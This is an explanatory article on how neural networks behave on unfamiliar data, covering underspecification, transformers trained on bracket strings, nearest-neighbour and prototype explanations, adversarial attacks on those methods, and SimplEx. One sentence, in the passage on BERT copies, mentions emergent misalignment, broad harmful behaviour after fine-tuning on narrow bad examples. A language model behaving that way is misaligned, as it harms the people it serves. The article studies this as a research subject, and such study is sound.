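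Where the drift does occur, designers can use it to make a network decline to answer on unfamiliar data. Suppose a network predicts the reward for each choice, with 1 point for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same label earns an average of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5. If the predictions drift towards the average for each choice, declining becomes the best option. In tests on four image datasets, networks of this kind declined more often as the data became less familiar. Standard classifiers almost never declined, because declining was never the right answer in their training data.

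Large language models may have a similar default. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) reports that the answers a model invents for unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the responses paired with unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. If those responses are "I don't know", the model is more likely to give that answer to other unfamiliar questions.

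### Which account applies

Rocha and colleagues try to reconcile the two patterns. They argue that runaway growth occurs only in networks that predict unbounded numbers without normalisation, and they attribute the drift to high-dimensional inputs, normalisation and softmax, whose outputs can't exceed 100%. Their explanation is only partly convincing, because softmax limits probabilities but doesn't prevent overconfidence, as the theorem about ReLU classifiers shows. Kang and colleagues also saw similar shrinking in networks with and without normalisation.

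The way an input is unusual seems to matter more. The theorem covers inputs that keep their direction and grow in size. Sketches and blurred photographs stay within the normal range of brightness but have an unfamiliar pattern, so their representations tend to point in directions the weights respond to weakly. Scaling such an input up without limit would eventually make even a weak response large in a ReLU network without normalisation.

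A network's predictions can drift towards the constant and still be confident. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence fell from 95% on familiar photographs to 80% on house numbers. This is the direction Kang and colleagues describe, but full reversion would have lowered it to about 10%. Their results are also averages over datasets, so they don't establish what will happen with a single image.

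Knowing the architecture and the kind of change therefore helps to predict how a network will behave. If an unnormalised ReLU network estimates house prices, an engineer can expect it to continue its last trend for a house far larger than any in the training data. If an image classifier receives increasingly blurry photographs, its confidence is more likely to fall. For many other changes, the network's behaviour depends on which rule it has learned.

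### The same test score, different behaviour

Several rules often fit the training data equally well. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) gives the example of sin(x) and its polynomial approximation x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880. Between −π and π the two never differ by more than 0.007, so slightly noisy data from that range can't distinguish them. At 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. Giving a network sin(x) and cos(x) as its inputs removes the ambiguity, because distant values of x then produce the same inputs as values in the training range, but this works only if the engineer already knows that the pattern repeats.

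*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. This becomes a problem when the models behave differently on data from other sources.

In underspecification, different solutions fit the training data equally well, and an arbitrary choice such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples, can determine which one the network learns. In the usual account of shortcuts, by contrast, relying on the wrong feature improves performance on the training data, so repeating the training should produce the same defect each time.

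D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did little to predict how well it would do. On average, two copies gave different labels to 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings, compared with 25% of ordinary photographs of the same classes.

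The same thing happened with a network that detects diabetic eye disease. Ten copies trained with different random numbers performed similarly on images from the types of camera in the training data, but their performance varied more on images from a new type.

Language models that score alike on familiar data can differ widely on new data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the familiar test. On new pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Such unexpected behaviour is also relevant to emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can appear after a language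 model is fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples.

### Three rules for the same brackets

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to label strings of up to 40 brackets "true" or "false". They designed the task so that two rules fitted every training example. One rule calls a string true if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The other also requires the brackets to nest properly, so that, reading from left to right, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones.

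| String | Equal numbers? | Properly nested? | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | Yes | Yes | Training, labelled "true" |
|)) | No | No | Training, labelled "false" |
|)( | Yes | No | New test strings only |

All the transformers reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the kinds seen in training. Li and colleagues then gave each one 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but improper nesting, and recorded how many it labeled false. A network that counts brackets would label none of them false, while one that checks nesting would label all of them false.

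Besides networks that roughly followed one of these two rules, Li and colleagues found a third group that they had not planned for. Eighteen networks classified a new string as true if it began with an opening bracket and false if it began with a closing one. None of them used this rule on familiar strings, where it would have mislabelled half of the false examples. The researchers think the rule is left over from early in training, and that the network suppresses it on familiar strings but not on new ones. Many other one-layer networks seemed to go through a phase of classifying new strings by their first bracket, which supports this explanation.

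Not every network fit one of the three rules exactly. Sixty-six followed the counting rule perfectly on the new strings. Only three followed the nesting rule perfectly, and another 25 called at least 90% of the new strings false. Many of the deeper networks fell in between.

Depth had a large effect on which rule the networks learned. No network with a single layer learned the nesting rule. Of the 66 networks that counted perfectly, 61 had one layer, none had two and five had three. Networks with two layers leaned most towards the nesting rule, and those with three varied most.

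The effect of weight decay, a setting that pushes weights towards zero during training, depended on the network's depth. Every one-layer network trained with weight decay learned to count, while 18 of the 30 trained without it judged new strings by the first bracket. Weight decay also made counting more likely in three-layer networks, but it made nesting more likely in two-layer networks. So weight decay probably doesn't always select the simplest rule, unless the simplest rule changes with depth.

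The random starting weights and the random order of the training examples also mattered. Li and colleagues varied each separately, and either change could have a large effect on the share of new strings that a network classified as false, in the most extreme cases moving it by more than 90 percentage points. The number of attention heads per layer made no significant difference.

### Forecasting the rule from familiar data

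Li and colleagues then tried to predict each network's rule without looking at its answers to new strings. They examined its attention heads, the parts of a transformer that set how much weight each token gives to earlier ones. At the end of a string, some heads gave clearly different weights to violations, the positions where more brackets had closed than opened. In `())(`, the only violation is the third bracket. The researchers called a head hierarchical if it separated violations from other positions in at least 80% of the relevant familiar strings.

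The forecast was that a network with at least one hierarchical head would follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head did so, meaning that they classified more than half of the new strings as false. Of all the networks that followed the rule by this measure, 68% had such a head.

As a harder test, Li and colleagues fitted several forecasting methods on 150 networks and tested them on the other 120, repeating this for 50 random splits. They also tested the methods on networks with combinations of depth and weight decay missing from the fitting data. The table shows the AUC, which here is the chance that a method ranks a network from the nesting group above one from outside it.

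| Basis of the forecast | AUC on random splits | AUC on unseen training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Summary statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If similar networks are available for comparison, the training settings give a better forecast than the attention patterns do. For networks trained with unfamiliar settings, the settings are almost useless as a forecast, but the attention patterns still help. The results for unfamiliar settings come from only six combinations, however, and an AUC of 0.73 is too low to rely on for any single network.

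The method also worked, less precisely, on 79 language models that turned English statements into questions. The correct question for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" begins with "does", the auxiliary verb of the main clause, but a model that moves the first auxiliary begins with "doesn't". In the training sentences, both rules always picked the same word. Models with an attention head that attended strongly to the main auxiliary usually applied the correct rule to new sentences (AUC 0.76). All 79 models shared their settings and differed essentially only in their seeds, so the settings could not have predicted which models would apply the correct rule.

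In the bracket networks, most hierarchical heads interfered with the nesting rule, even though they were a sign that a network would follow it. Li and colleagues found this by making every head give equal weight to all earlier tokens. They sorted the networks by how their heads behaved on the new strings. Where a head consistently favoured violations, the change made the network follow the rule less, as expected if such heads carry out the rule. But most hierarchical heads favoured violations only if the string ended on one, and favoured the other positions if it didn't. In networks with these heads, the change made the network follow the rule more.

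The reversal depends on how the researchers sorted the heads. When they sorted them by their behaviour on familiar strings, as they had for the forecast, removing either type tended to weaken the nesting rule. A quarter of the heads of the more common type also began to favour violations on the new strings. In the question task, removing the predictive heads made almost no difference.

Tests on familiar data would have revealed little of this. Equalising the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and the size of a network's drop correlated only weakly (0.24) with the effect on new strings. A component can therefore seem unimportant in an ordinary test and still matter a lot on unusual inputs. The attention patterns are better evidence for predicting how a network will behave on new strings than for explaining why it behaves that way.

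It is still uncertain whether this approach works on large networks. Li and colleagues knew the candidate rules in advance and had hundreds of networks to compare, which is rarely possible in practice. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues studied 48 image classifiers on more realistic data in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026). For each class, they extracted the network's circuit, the small set of units and connections that produces the prediction. Their score is high if a class keeps the same circuit across image styles and different classes have different circuits.

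The score's ranking of the classifiers correlated at 0.88 with their ranking by accuracy on an unfamiliar style, compared with 0.58 for a standard measure of representation similarity. Such a score can help an engineer choose between classifiers, but it doesn't predict how the chosen one will handle a particular kind of image. Its theoretical guarantee also assumes that better circuit scores go with better accuracy.

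### Explanations that use only the training data

All 270 bracket networks were trained on the same 200,000 strings, so any explanation computed from those strings alone is the same for a network that counts brackets and one that checks nesting, even though the two give opposite answers to `)(`.

Suppose an explanation lists the possible training strings most like )(, comparing them bracket by bracket. Reversing either bracket makes the numbers of opening and closing brackets unequal, so every string that differs by one bracket would have the label "false". The list suggests that the network will also answer "false" for )(, which is right if the network learned the nesting rule but wrong if it learned the counting rule. Adding more strings of the same kinds would not help distinguish the two rules, because both label all of them correctly.

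An explanation can distinguish the two networks only if it uses something specific to each, such as its latent representations, its weights or the course of its training. Even then, the choice of inputs to examine matters. Nothing in the 18 networks' answers to familiar strings showed that they would classify new ones by the first bracket.

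## What do nearest neighbours and prototypes show about a prediction?

Listing an input's nearest neighbours is one of the simplest ways to explain a prediction using the particular network and not just its training data. These neighbours are the training examples whose latent representations are closest to the input's. Researchers have also used the neighbours' labels to compute a warning score, used the neighbours to determine the answer, and built networks that compare parts of an image with stored patches called prototypes. The examples can suggest why an error happened, but they are weaker evidence that an answer is right, because a network can represent very different inputs in the same way.

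### Counting the neighbours that disagree

A network's last layer may favour one answer while its earlier layers still group the input with examples of another class. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, use such disagreements as a warning. Their method has four steps:

1. Run every training example through the finished network and store its representation at each layer.
2. For a new input, find the k training examples with the most similar representations at each layer. Papernot and McDaniel used k = 75 and measured similarity by the angle between representations, ignoring their length.
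3. For each possible label, count the neighbours across all layers that have a different label.
4. Compare this count with the counts for a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples kept out of training. The label's score is the share of calibration examples whose own count, for their correct label, is at least as high.

The label with the highest score becomes the prediction, and that score is its credibility.

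Suppose a network has three layers and we look up an input's five nearest neighbours at each. The table gives made-up results for a photograph of a cat and for a copy that an attacker has altered.

| | Original photograph | Altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours at layer 1 | 4 cats, 1 dog | 4 cats, 1 dog |
| Neighbours at layer 2 | 5 cats | 1 cat, 4 dogs |
| Neighbours at layer 3 | 5 cats | 5 dogs |
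| Disagree with "cat" | 1 | 10 |
| Disagree with "dog" | 14 | 5 |

In an example where ten calibration photographs have counts of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9, six of these counts are at least 1, so the prediction "cat" for the original has 60% credibility. Only two are at least 5, so the prediction "dog" for the altered copy has 20% credibility, even though all the copy's neighbours at the last layer are dogs.

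Credibility ranks an input against ordinary ones, so a system that rejects every input with credibility below 10% will also reject up to about a tenth of ordinary inputs.

Using the nearest neighbours to make the prediction hardly changed accuracy, which went from 99.2% to 99.1% on MNIST's handwritten digits, from 90.6% to 90.9% on house numbers, and from 93.4% to 93.6% on traffic signs. On out-of-distribution images, average credibility was much lower than the average softmax probability of the network's top prediction.

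| Training data | New images | Softmax share | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Printed letters | 33% | 6% |
| Handwritten digits | Digits rotated by 45° | 31% | 9% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 photographs | 52% | 15% |
| House numbers | House numbers rotated by 45° | 33% | 18% |

The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because credibility is lower on ordinary images too. In a later reimplementation, it averaged 66% on normal digits. Averages also don't show how many unfamiliar images a given threshold would catch.

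The neighbours can also help diagnose errors. An ImageNet classifier labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". Papernot and McDaniel looked up the ten nearest training images with that label and found seven black and three white basketball players, often with a ball in the air. This suggested that the ball had contributed to the error, perhaps along with skin colour. To test this, they cropped out the ball. The prediction changed to "racket", and the nearest images were of white tennis players, with green backgrounds like the one in the photograph.

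The method can also expose shortcuts in text. Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, removed one word at a time and measured how far the share of neighbours supporting the prediction fell. They tested a network that judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Whenever "nobody" appeared in a contradiction, it was the most important word. Other researchers had already found that "nobody" strongly indicates that label in the dataset, so the network was probably relying on the word instead of comparing the sentences.

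### Attacks on the neighbour count

Papernot and McDaniel first tried attacks that target only the network's final answer, not the neighbours. On digits altered by the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues, accuracy was 27.1% for the network alone and 54.9% with the neighbours. A many-step version reduced these figures to 0.7% and 16.8%. Against an attack that searches for the smallest change that alters the network's answer, the neighbours raised accuracy from 0.7% to 94.4%, because the early layers still placed most of the altered digits near examples of the right class.

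They also designed an attack on their own method, which altered an image until its first-layer representation resembled that of one image from another class. The attack fooled the method on 19.6% of digits and 70.0% of house numbers. The successful images often looked ambiguous to people too, which suggested to the researchers that an attacker would have to change what the image shows.

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, found the method less robust than an earlier attack had suggested. A neighbour count changes in jumps, so an attacker can't use it to work out which small change would help. They replaced the jumps with a smooth curve and moved each image towards many examples of the wrong class at every layer. Changing each pixel by at most a fifth of its range cut accuracy on digits from 98.8% to 17.4%, while the earlier attack had left it at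 88.9%. The digits usually remained readable.

Sitawarin and Wagner did not design the attack to raise credibility, and most of the altered digits had low credibility. But 28% still passed a credibility threshold of 10%, or 43% when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of its range. The same threshold lowered accuracy on normal digits to 91.2%.

In *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2020) used a stronger attack and measured the average size of the change needed to fool each model. They calculated size as the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes. The average was 1.40 for an ordinary network, 1.75 for Deep k-Nearest Neighbours and 2.83 for a network with adversarial training. Getting every neighbour to support the wrong class required a change of 4.03, which people could easily see. Credibility is therefore a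 better warning than the softmax share, at least on digits, but adversarial training protects against attacks better than Deep k-Nearest Neighbours does.

### Letting the examples produce the answer

If a network makes a prediction and a separate search finds similar examples, the examples may have little to do with the prediction. Deep k-Nearest Neighbours avoids this because its prediction is a vote among the neighbours' labels, but with 75 neighbours at each of four layers there are 300 votes, too many for anyone to inspect. Simpler versions use a single layer and fewer examples.

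*Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Boström and colleagues, 2025) describes EBE-DNN, a method that takes the representations from one layer of a trained network, finds the k nearest training examples and returns their most common label. If k is 10, those ten images and their labels fully determine the prediction. The choice of layer affected accuracy far more than the number of neighbours did. On CIFAR-10, EBE-DNN was about as accurate as the original ResNet18 when it used layer 16 or 19, but much less accurate with layer 15. On MNIST and a similar collection of clothing images, it was often more accurate than the network, and the middle layers gave the best results.

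The layer also affects what the explanation seems to show. For a photograph of a blue car on a white background, early layers retrieved images with similar colours, including many that were not cars. Middle layers retrieved cars with similar fronts and headlights, and some deeper layers retrieved vehicles that looked quite different. A person who saw only one of these lists might conclude that colour was decisive or irrelevant, depending on the list.

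In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) replaced the last step of language models with one of three simple classifiers: a neighbour vote, a decision tree, or a rule that picks the nearest of a few clusters. They tested these on three models and two tasks, detecting toxic statements and judging whether one sentence follows from another. With the neighbour vote, accuracy changed by between −0.77% and +0.96%. In the model with the largest gain, however, the share of toxic statements that the classifier caught fell by 5.6%.

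Su and colleagues stress that the examples explain the wrapper's answers, not the original network's. The guarantee holds only if the neighbour vote makes the decision. If a company keeps using the original network and looks up neighbours only when a customer complains, the neighbours may not be the reason for the decision.

Even then, the neighbour vote explains only the last step of a prediction. Su and colleagues looked for training examples whose removal would change a given answer, and with the neighbour vote they found them for every test input. They had to remove a median of 211 examples for toxic statements and about 78 for the sentence task. But they kept the representations fixed, even though the removed examples had helped to shape them during training. The vote also doesn't explain why the network placed two examples close together. The same limit applies to La Rosa, Capobianco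 and Nardi's *Memory Wrap* (2021), which feeds the last layer a weighted mixture of stored examples along with the input.

### Distance to the other classes

A neighbour with a different label can be as informative as one with the predicted label. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance* (Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2025) starts from the observation that unfamiliar inputs tend to lie closer to the boundaries between classes. For each class other than the predicted one, the method finds the nearest training example that the network assigns to that class. The input's score is its average distance to these examples divided by its distance from the average training representation, and a low score suggests that the input is unfamiliar.

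Suppose there are three classes, and a familiar image is 6 and 8 units from the nearest examples of the two other classes and 10 units from the average. The mean of 6 and 8 is 7, so the image's score is 7/10, or 0.7. An unfamiliar image with distances of 3, 5 and 10 scores 4/10, or 0.4.

The table shows the share of out-of-distribution images that each method wrongly accepted, averaged over four collections, when its threshold accepted 95% of familiar images. ImageNet-200 is a selection of 200 ImageNet classes.

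| Basis of the warning | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax share | 31.5% | 57.0% | 45.3% |
| Distance to near training examples of any class | 24.1% | 53.3% | 39.0% |
| Quick estimate of distance to class boundaries | 23.8% | 51.4% | 35.0% |
| Distance to nearest examples of other classes | 29.5% | 13.8% | 33.6% |

The new method was far better on CIFAR-100, slightly better on ImageNet-200 and worse than two other methods on CIFAR-10. A variant that starts from the nearest example and then swaps individual features reached 25.8% on CIFAR-10 but only 22.3% on CIFAR-100. Stoica and colleagues suggest that the method benefits from more classes because it then measures the distance to more boundaries. That doesn't explain why its advantage was so small on ImageNet-200, which has 200 classes.

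The search also yields examples to show the user. Stoica and colleagues trained a network on the digits 0 to 5 and gave it an 8, which it labelled "3". They displayed its nearest like neighbours, the closest training images of a 3, next to its nearest unlike neighbours, the closest images of other digits. None of the images closely resembled the 8, and in the latent representation the 8 was closer to the 2s than to the 3s. A person could reasonably conclude that the input belonged to none of the six classes. The warning score was less reliable in this test. The threshold that accepted 95% of familiar digits also accepted 44% of unfamiliar ones. The evidence for the displays comes from case studies, without user tests.

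### Networks that compare patches

Nearest neighbours that are whole images don't show which part of the input image mattered to the prediction. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) built ProtoPNet, a network that compares parts of an image with parts of training images, and trained it to identify 200 species of bird.

The early layers turn a photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of patches, each with its own latent representation. The network stores ten prototypes for each species. For each prototype, it finds the closest patch in the photograph and converts the squared distance d² into a similarity score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant. If ε is 0.0001, a squared distance of 0.02 scores 3.9 and one of 0.3 scores 1.5. The logit for each species is a weighted sum of these scores.

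Training has three stages. First, gradient descent adjusts the early layers and the prototypes together. Extra terms in the loss pull each image's patches towards prototypes of its own species and push them away from the others. Next, training replaces each prototype with the closest patch from a training image of its species, so that people can look at it. Finally, it adjusts the weights of the sum. In one example, the network recognised a red-bellied woodpecker partly because the bird's head scored 6.5 for similarity to a stored woodpecker head and its wing scored 4.4 for similarity to a stored wing.

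ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points lower to 2.9 points higher than that of an ordinary network of the same design. Its similarity scores produce the prediction, which is an advantage over searching for similar examples afterwards. But showing the matched patches is useful only if they look alike to people for the same reason that the network scores them as similar.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that this can fail in both directions. They took photographs that ProtoPNet classified correctly, with a head prototype matching the bird's head, and changed each colour value by at most 8/255 to move the match elsewhere. In one photograph, the head prototype now matched the bird's stomach, with a higher score. The photographs looked the same and the network still named the right species, so only the explanation was wrong.

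In the other experiment, which involved no attacker, Hoffmann and colleagues saved the training images of 100 randomly chosen species as heavily compressed JPEG files, which leaves faint traces in the images, and trained new networks on them. Patches from a compressed test photograph of one of those species matched sensible prototypes with high scores. The scores dropped sharply when the same photograph was left uncompressed, though it looked almost identical, and accuracy fell as well. The network had learned to use the compression traces as a shortcut, which the display didn't reveal because it showed only one bird's head next to another.

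The published examples show that these failures occur, but not how often. Hoffmann and colleagues report that adversarial training and more varied training images make ProtoPNet more robust but somewhat less accurate. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) proposes another remedy, which is to explain the prototypes themselves. That could help with compression traces if the explanation covered them, but one limited to colour and shape would miss them.

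### Does a close neighbour mean a safe answer?

A prediction can be wrong even when the input's close neighbours all share the predicted label. For example, the number-pair classifier with only the unit ReLU(x1 − x2) wrongly labels (4, 7) "same". It represents (4, 7) as 0, just as it does (5, 5), (6, 6) and every other equal pair. The nearest neighbours of (4, 7) are therefore at a distance of zero, and because they all have the label "same", the wrong answer gets 100% credibility.

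Deep k-Nearest Neighbours counts the neighbours' labels without checking how close the neighbours are. An input far from all the training data still has 75 nearest neighbours, and if their labels happen to agree, the prediction gets high credibility. Methods that measure distance avoid this problem, but they can't detect a difference that the network's layers have discarded.

Image classifiers map some unfamiliar images close to familiar ones. Stoica and colleagues tested two ways to warn of unfamiliar images with ImageNet-200. The first used the distance to near training examples, and the second used the nearest examples of other classes. At the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the first accepted 73.9% of the images in SSB-hard, a collection that contains classes closely resembling familiar ones, and the second accepted 73.6%. With another collection, the second accepted only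 1.6%.

If 10% of a system's incoming images resembled those in SSB-hard and the rest were familiar, about 8% of the images that passed the first of these checks would still be unfamiliar, so passing would offer little reassurance. Among the images that failed, about 37% would be unfamiliar. A lack of close neighbours is therefore a better reason to doubt a prediction than their presence is to trust it.

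Close neighbours offer even less protection against shortcuts, because the input may closely resemble the training data. If a chest X-ray network relies on a hospital's marker, the nearest neighbours of a sick patient's scan may be scans of healthy patients with the same marker, which would all support the wrong diagnosis.

Nearest neighbours and prototypes also do little to help forecast a network's mistakes. They need the network's representation of the new input, and by the time the network has computed that, it has done most of the computation for its answer. An engineer could run the network on a sample of new images and count the warnings, but couldn't tell from the count which mistakes to expect.

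## What does rebuilding a representation from known examples reveal?

*Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues, 2021) introduced SimplEx, a method that tries to rebuild a network's representation of an input by blending those of known examples. It reports how much each example contributes to the blend. It also reports how much of the representation the blend leaves unexplained, which a list of nearest neighbours doesn't show. The reference examples, called the corpus, don't have to come from the training data, so doctors could use patients they have treated themselves.

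### Blending known examples

SimplEx blends latent representations instead of inputs, because a network's output for the average of two photographs is generally not the average of its outputs for each. It assumes that the network has the form f(x) = l(g(x)), where g turns the input x into the representation h at the last hidden layer, and l is a linear function that turns h into the output. Most classifiers have this form if we treat the logits, before the softmax, as the output. Because l is linear, a blend of 30% of one representation and 70% of another has 30% of the first one's logits plus 70% of the second one's.

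If the corpus examples have representations c1 to cn, SimplEx looks for the weights that bring the blend

w1·c1 + w2·c2 + … + wn·cn

as close as possible to h. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one, so the blend is a weighted average. All the points that such averages can reach form the convex hull of the corpus, which for three points in a plane is the triangle between them. The distance from h to the closest point in the hull is the corpus residual.

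Suppose the hidden layer has two units and the corpus has three examples, with representations (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). A new input at (1, 1) lies inside the triangle they form, and SimplEx rebuilds it exactly with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. An input at (4, 4) lies outside the triangle. SimplEx can get no closer than (2, 2), halfway between the second and third examples, which leaves a residual of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.83.

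The residual also limits the difference between the real and rebuilt outputs, which is at most the residual times the largest factor by which the last layer can stretch any vector. If the output is the sum of the two units, this factor is √2. The output is 8 for (4, 4) and 4 for its rebuilt version, (2, 2), so the error is 4, which is exactly the limit (√2 × 2.83). For (1, 1), the real and rebuilt outputs are both 2.

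SimplEx finds the weights by gradient descent, starting from an equal weight for every example. A softmax keeps the weights positive and makes them add up to one. An optional penalty pushes all but a chosen number of weights to zero, so the user sees only a few examples.

### Crediting the features

A large weight on a past patient doesn't show whether his age, his treatment or something else made him relevant. To find out, SimplEx compares each corpus example with a baseline input that is meant to be uninformative. Crabbé and colleagues used a black image for handwritten digits and a patient with average values for medical data. SimplEx moves in a straight line from the baseline to the corpus example and tracks how much each feature shifts the latent representation. The total shift due to feature i is the integrated Jacobian:

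ji = (xi − bi) × the average of ∂g/∂xi along the line

Here xi and bi are the feature's values in the corpus example and the baseline, and ∂g/∂xi is the rate at which the representation changes with that feature. This shift is a vector, so SimplEx reduces it to one number by measuring how far it goes in the direction from the baseline's representation to the new input's. The number is positive if the feature moves the representation towards the new input's and negative if it moves it away. If the reconstruction is exact, these numbers add up to one when each is multiplied by its example's weight.

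In the two-unit example, suppose each unit copies one of two positive input features. If the baseline is (0, 0) and the new input is (1, 1), the first feature of the corpus example (4, 0) and the second feature of (0, 4) each score 0.5. If the baseline is (2, 0) instead, the first feature of (4, 0) scores −0.25, because its value of 4 is above the baseline's 2 while the new input's 1 is below it. The same feature can therefore count for or against the match, depending on the baseline.

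Crabbé and colleagues tested the scores with a corpus of 500 MNIST digits. For each of 100 test images, they blacked out the highest-scoring pixels in every corpus image and measured how much the residual grew. When they blacked out only a few pixels, the residual grew significantly more than when they chose the pixels by integrated gradients, a standard method that credits features for their effect on the output. When they blacked out more pixels, the two methods did about equally well.

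These scores concern the features of the corpus examples. *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations* (2022) instead describes a method for identifying which features of an input make its representation similar to those of a chosen corpus. A radiologist might use it to find which part of a new X-ray makes it resemble old ones.

### How well the blends fit

Crabbé and colleagues measured the fit on two tasks. One network, trained on 35,700 American patients, predicted whether a patient would die of prostate cancer and was right about 85% of the time. The other classified MNIST digits. The corpus contained 100 patients for the first task and 1,000 images for the second, and both networks had 50 units in the last hidden layer.

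The measure of fit, R², is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always using the average of the test examples. SimplEx scored close to 1 on both tasks, for both representations and outputs, and needed only about five corpus examples to do so. Simple averages of the nearest neighbours fitted less well. They were most accurate with a few neighbours and got worse as more were added, because each further neighbour was less relevant.

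SimplEx's advantage over the neighbour averages is partly built in. It minimises the same error that R² measures in the latent space, and it can choose any average of neighbours as its blend, so without a limit on the number of examples, its best blend can't fit worse than a neighbour average. The small number of examples it needed is more informative.

Another baseline used the representer theorem, which expresses a prediction as a sum over the training examples. Its R² for the outputs was −7.2 on MNIST and about −66 million on the cancer data. The comparison was unfair, however, because the theorem requires the whole training set and Crabbé and colleagues gave the baseline only the corpus.

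### American and British patients

If SimplEx fits familiar inputs well, a poor fit may be a sign that an input is unfamiliar. Crabbé and colleagues tested this with a network trained on American cancer patients, which they applied to British patients, who were generally older and at earlier stages of the disease. They mixed 100 new patients from each country and rebuilt each patient's representation from a corpus of Americans. They then ranked all 200 by residual, the error left after rebuilding, and counted the British patients from the largest residual down.

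SimplEx found the British patients faster than two methods that measured the distance to an average of the seven nearest neighbours. No method separated the two groups completely, because some Americans resembled British patients. In a similar test, Crabbé and colleagues gave a digit classifier 100 digits and 100 handwritten letters. The neighbour averages detected the letters about as well as SimplEx did, so the advantage of blending depends on the data.

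This experiment tested whether the residual indicates where a patient comes from. Crabbé and colleagues sensibly advise doctors to be more sceptical when the residual is large, but they did not measure whether the network made more errors on those patients.

They came closer to that question with two British patients whom the network had misclassified. They imagined an American doctor and a British doctor, each with a corpus of 1,000 patients from their own country. The doctors know the network's prediction and the true outcome for everyone in their corpus, so they can check whether the network was right about the patients in the blend.

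For the first patient, the blends from both corpora consisted mostly of people whom the network had also misclassified, so both doctors would have reason to doubt the prediction.

For the second patient, the two corpora led to opposite conclusions. The American blend contained very similar patients, all correctly classified, so the prediction looked sound. In the British blend, the patient with the largest weight had been misclassified, and the British doctor would have been right to doubt the prediction.

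Crabbé and colleagues conclude that similar patients can have different outcomes in the two countries. If so, this is concept shift, which the residual can't detect because it depends only on the inputs. The British corpus could reveal the shift because it included British outcomes. A hospital that adopts a network from elsewhere therefore has a good reason to build a corpus from its own patients, even if their representations look no different from those of the training data.

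We can't tell how often such a warning would be a false alarm from two patients chosen because the network was wrong about them. Suppose the network misclassifies 15% of the patients in a corpus and its errors are spread at random. A blend of five patients would then include at least one error 56% of the time (1 − 0.85⁵), even when the new prediction was correct. A doctor who considered only the patient with the largest weight would see an error 15% of the time. Errors probably cluster among similar patients, which would make them a better warning than this calculation suggests, but we would need to check many patients to measure how much better.

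Crabbé and colleagues also caution that their cancer networks are only illustrations and should not be used in medicine. Some records followed a different convention for grading tumours, and some had missing values filled in inconsistently. Crabbé has published the code, but the patient data are private, so other researchers need special access to repeat the cancer experiments.

### What the residual can miss

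An unfamiliar input can have a residual of zero. If the two-unit digit classifier represents a photograph of a bicycle as (1, 1), SimplEx rebuilds that representation perfectly from the three digits in the corpus. Such coincidences may not be rare, since Kang and colleagues found that unusual inputs often produce smaller representations. For example, shrinking (4, 4) to a quarter of its size would move it to (1, 1).

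The hull can also contain large empty regions. The point (2, 2) is 2.83 away from all three corpus examples, but its residual is zero because it lies halfway between two of them. A method based on the distance to the nearest neighbour could flag this input, while SimplEx would not. This matters most when the two examples belong to different classes, because the network's answer is often doubtful at points between classes.

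The result also depends on the choice of corpus. Adding an example at (4, 4) would remove the warning for an input there, and deleting the one at (4, 0) would raise the residual of (1, 1) from 0 to 1, although the network stays the same. A large residual therefore shows that an input differs from the training data only if the corpus represents those data well. A corpus of one doctor's own patients may not. SimplEx is promoted partly for letting users choose the corpus, but ten clinicians surveyed by Crabbé and colleagues were divided on how important that is.

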